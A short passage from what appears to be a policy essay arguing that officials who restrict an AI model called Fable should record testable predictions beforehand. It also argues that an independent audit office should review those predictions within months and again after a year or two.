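Officials should also write down what they expect before they act. In June, for example, they could have predicted that the bypass would let Fable attack targets GPT-5.5 could not, or that software companies would repair a specific number of serious flaws before Fable returned. Outsiders could then have checked those predictions without guessing what the order was for. An office that had no part in the decision, such as Congress's audit office, should check them, with access to confidential data from the restricted company and its rivals. It should report once within a few months, while people still remember the details, and again after a year or two, when it can see whether customers and foreign governments changed what they bought.
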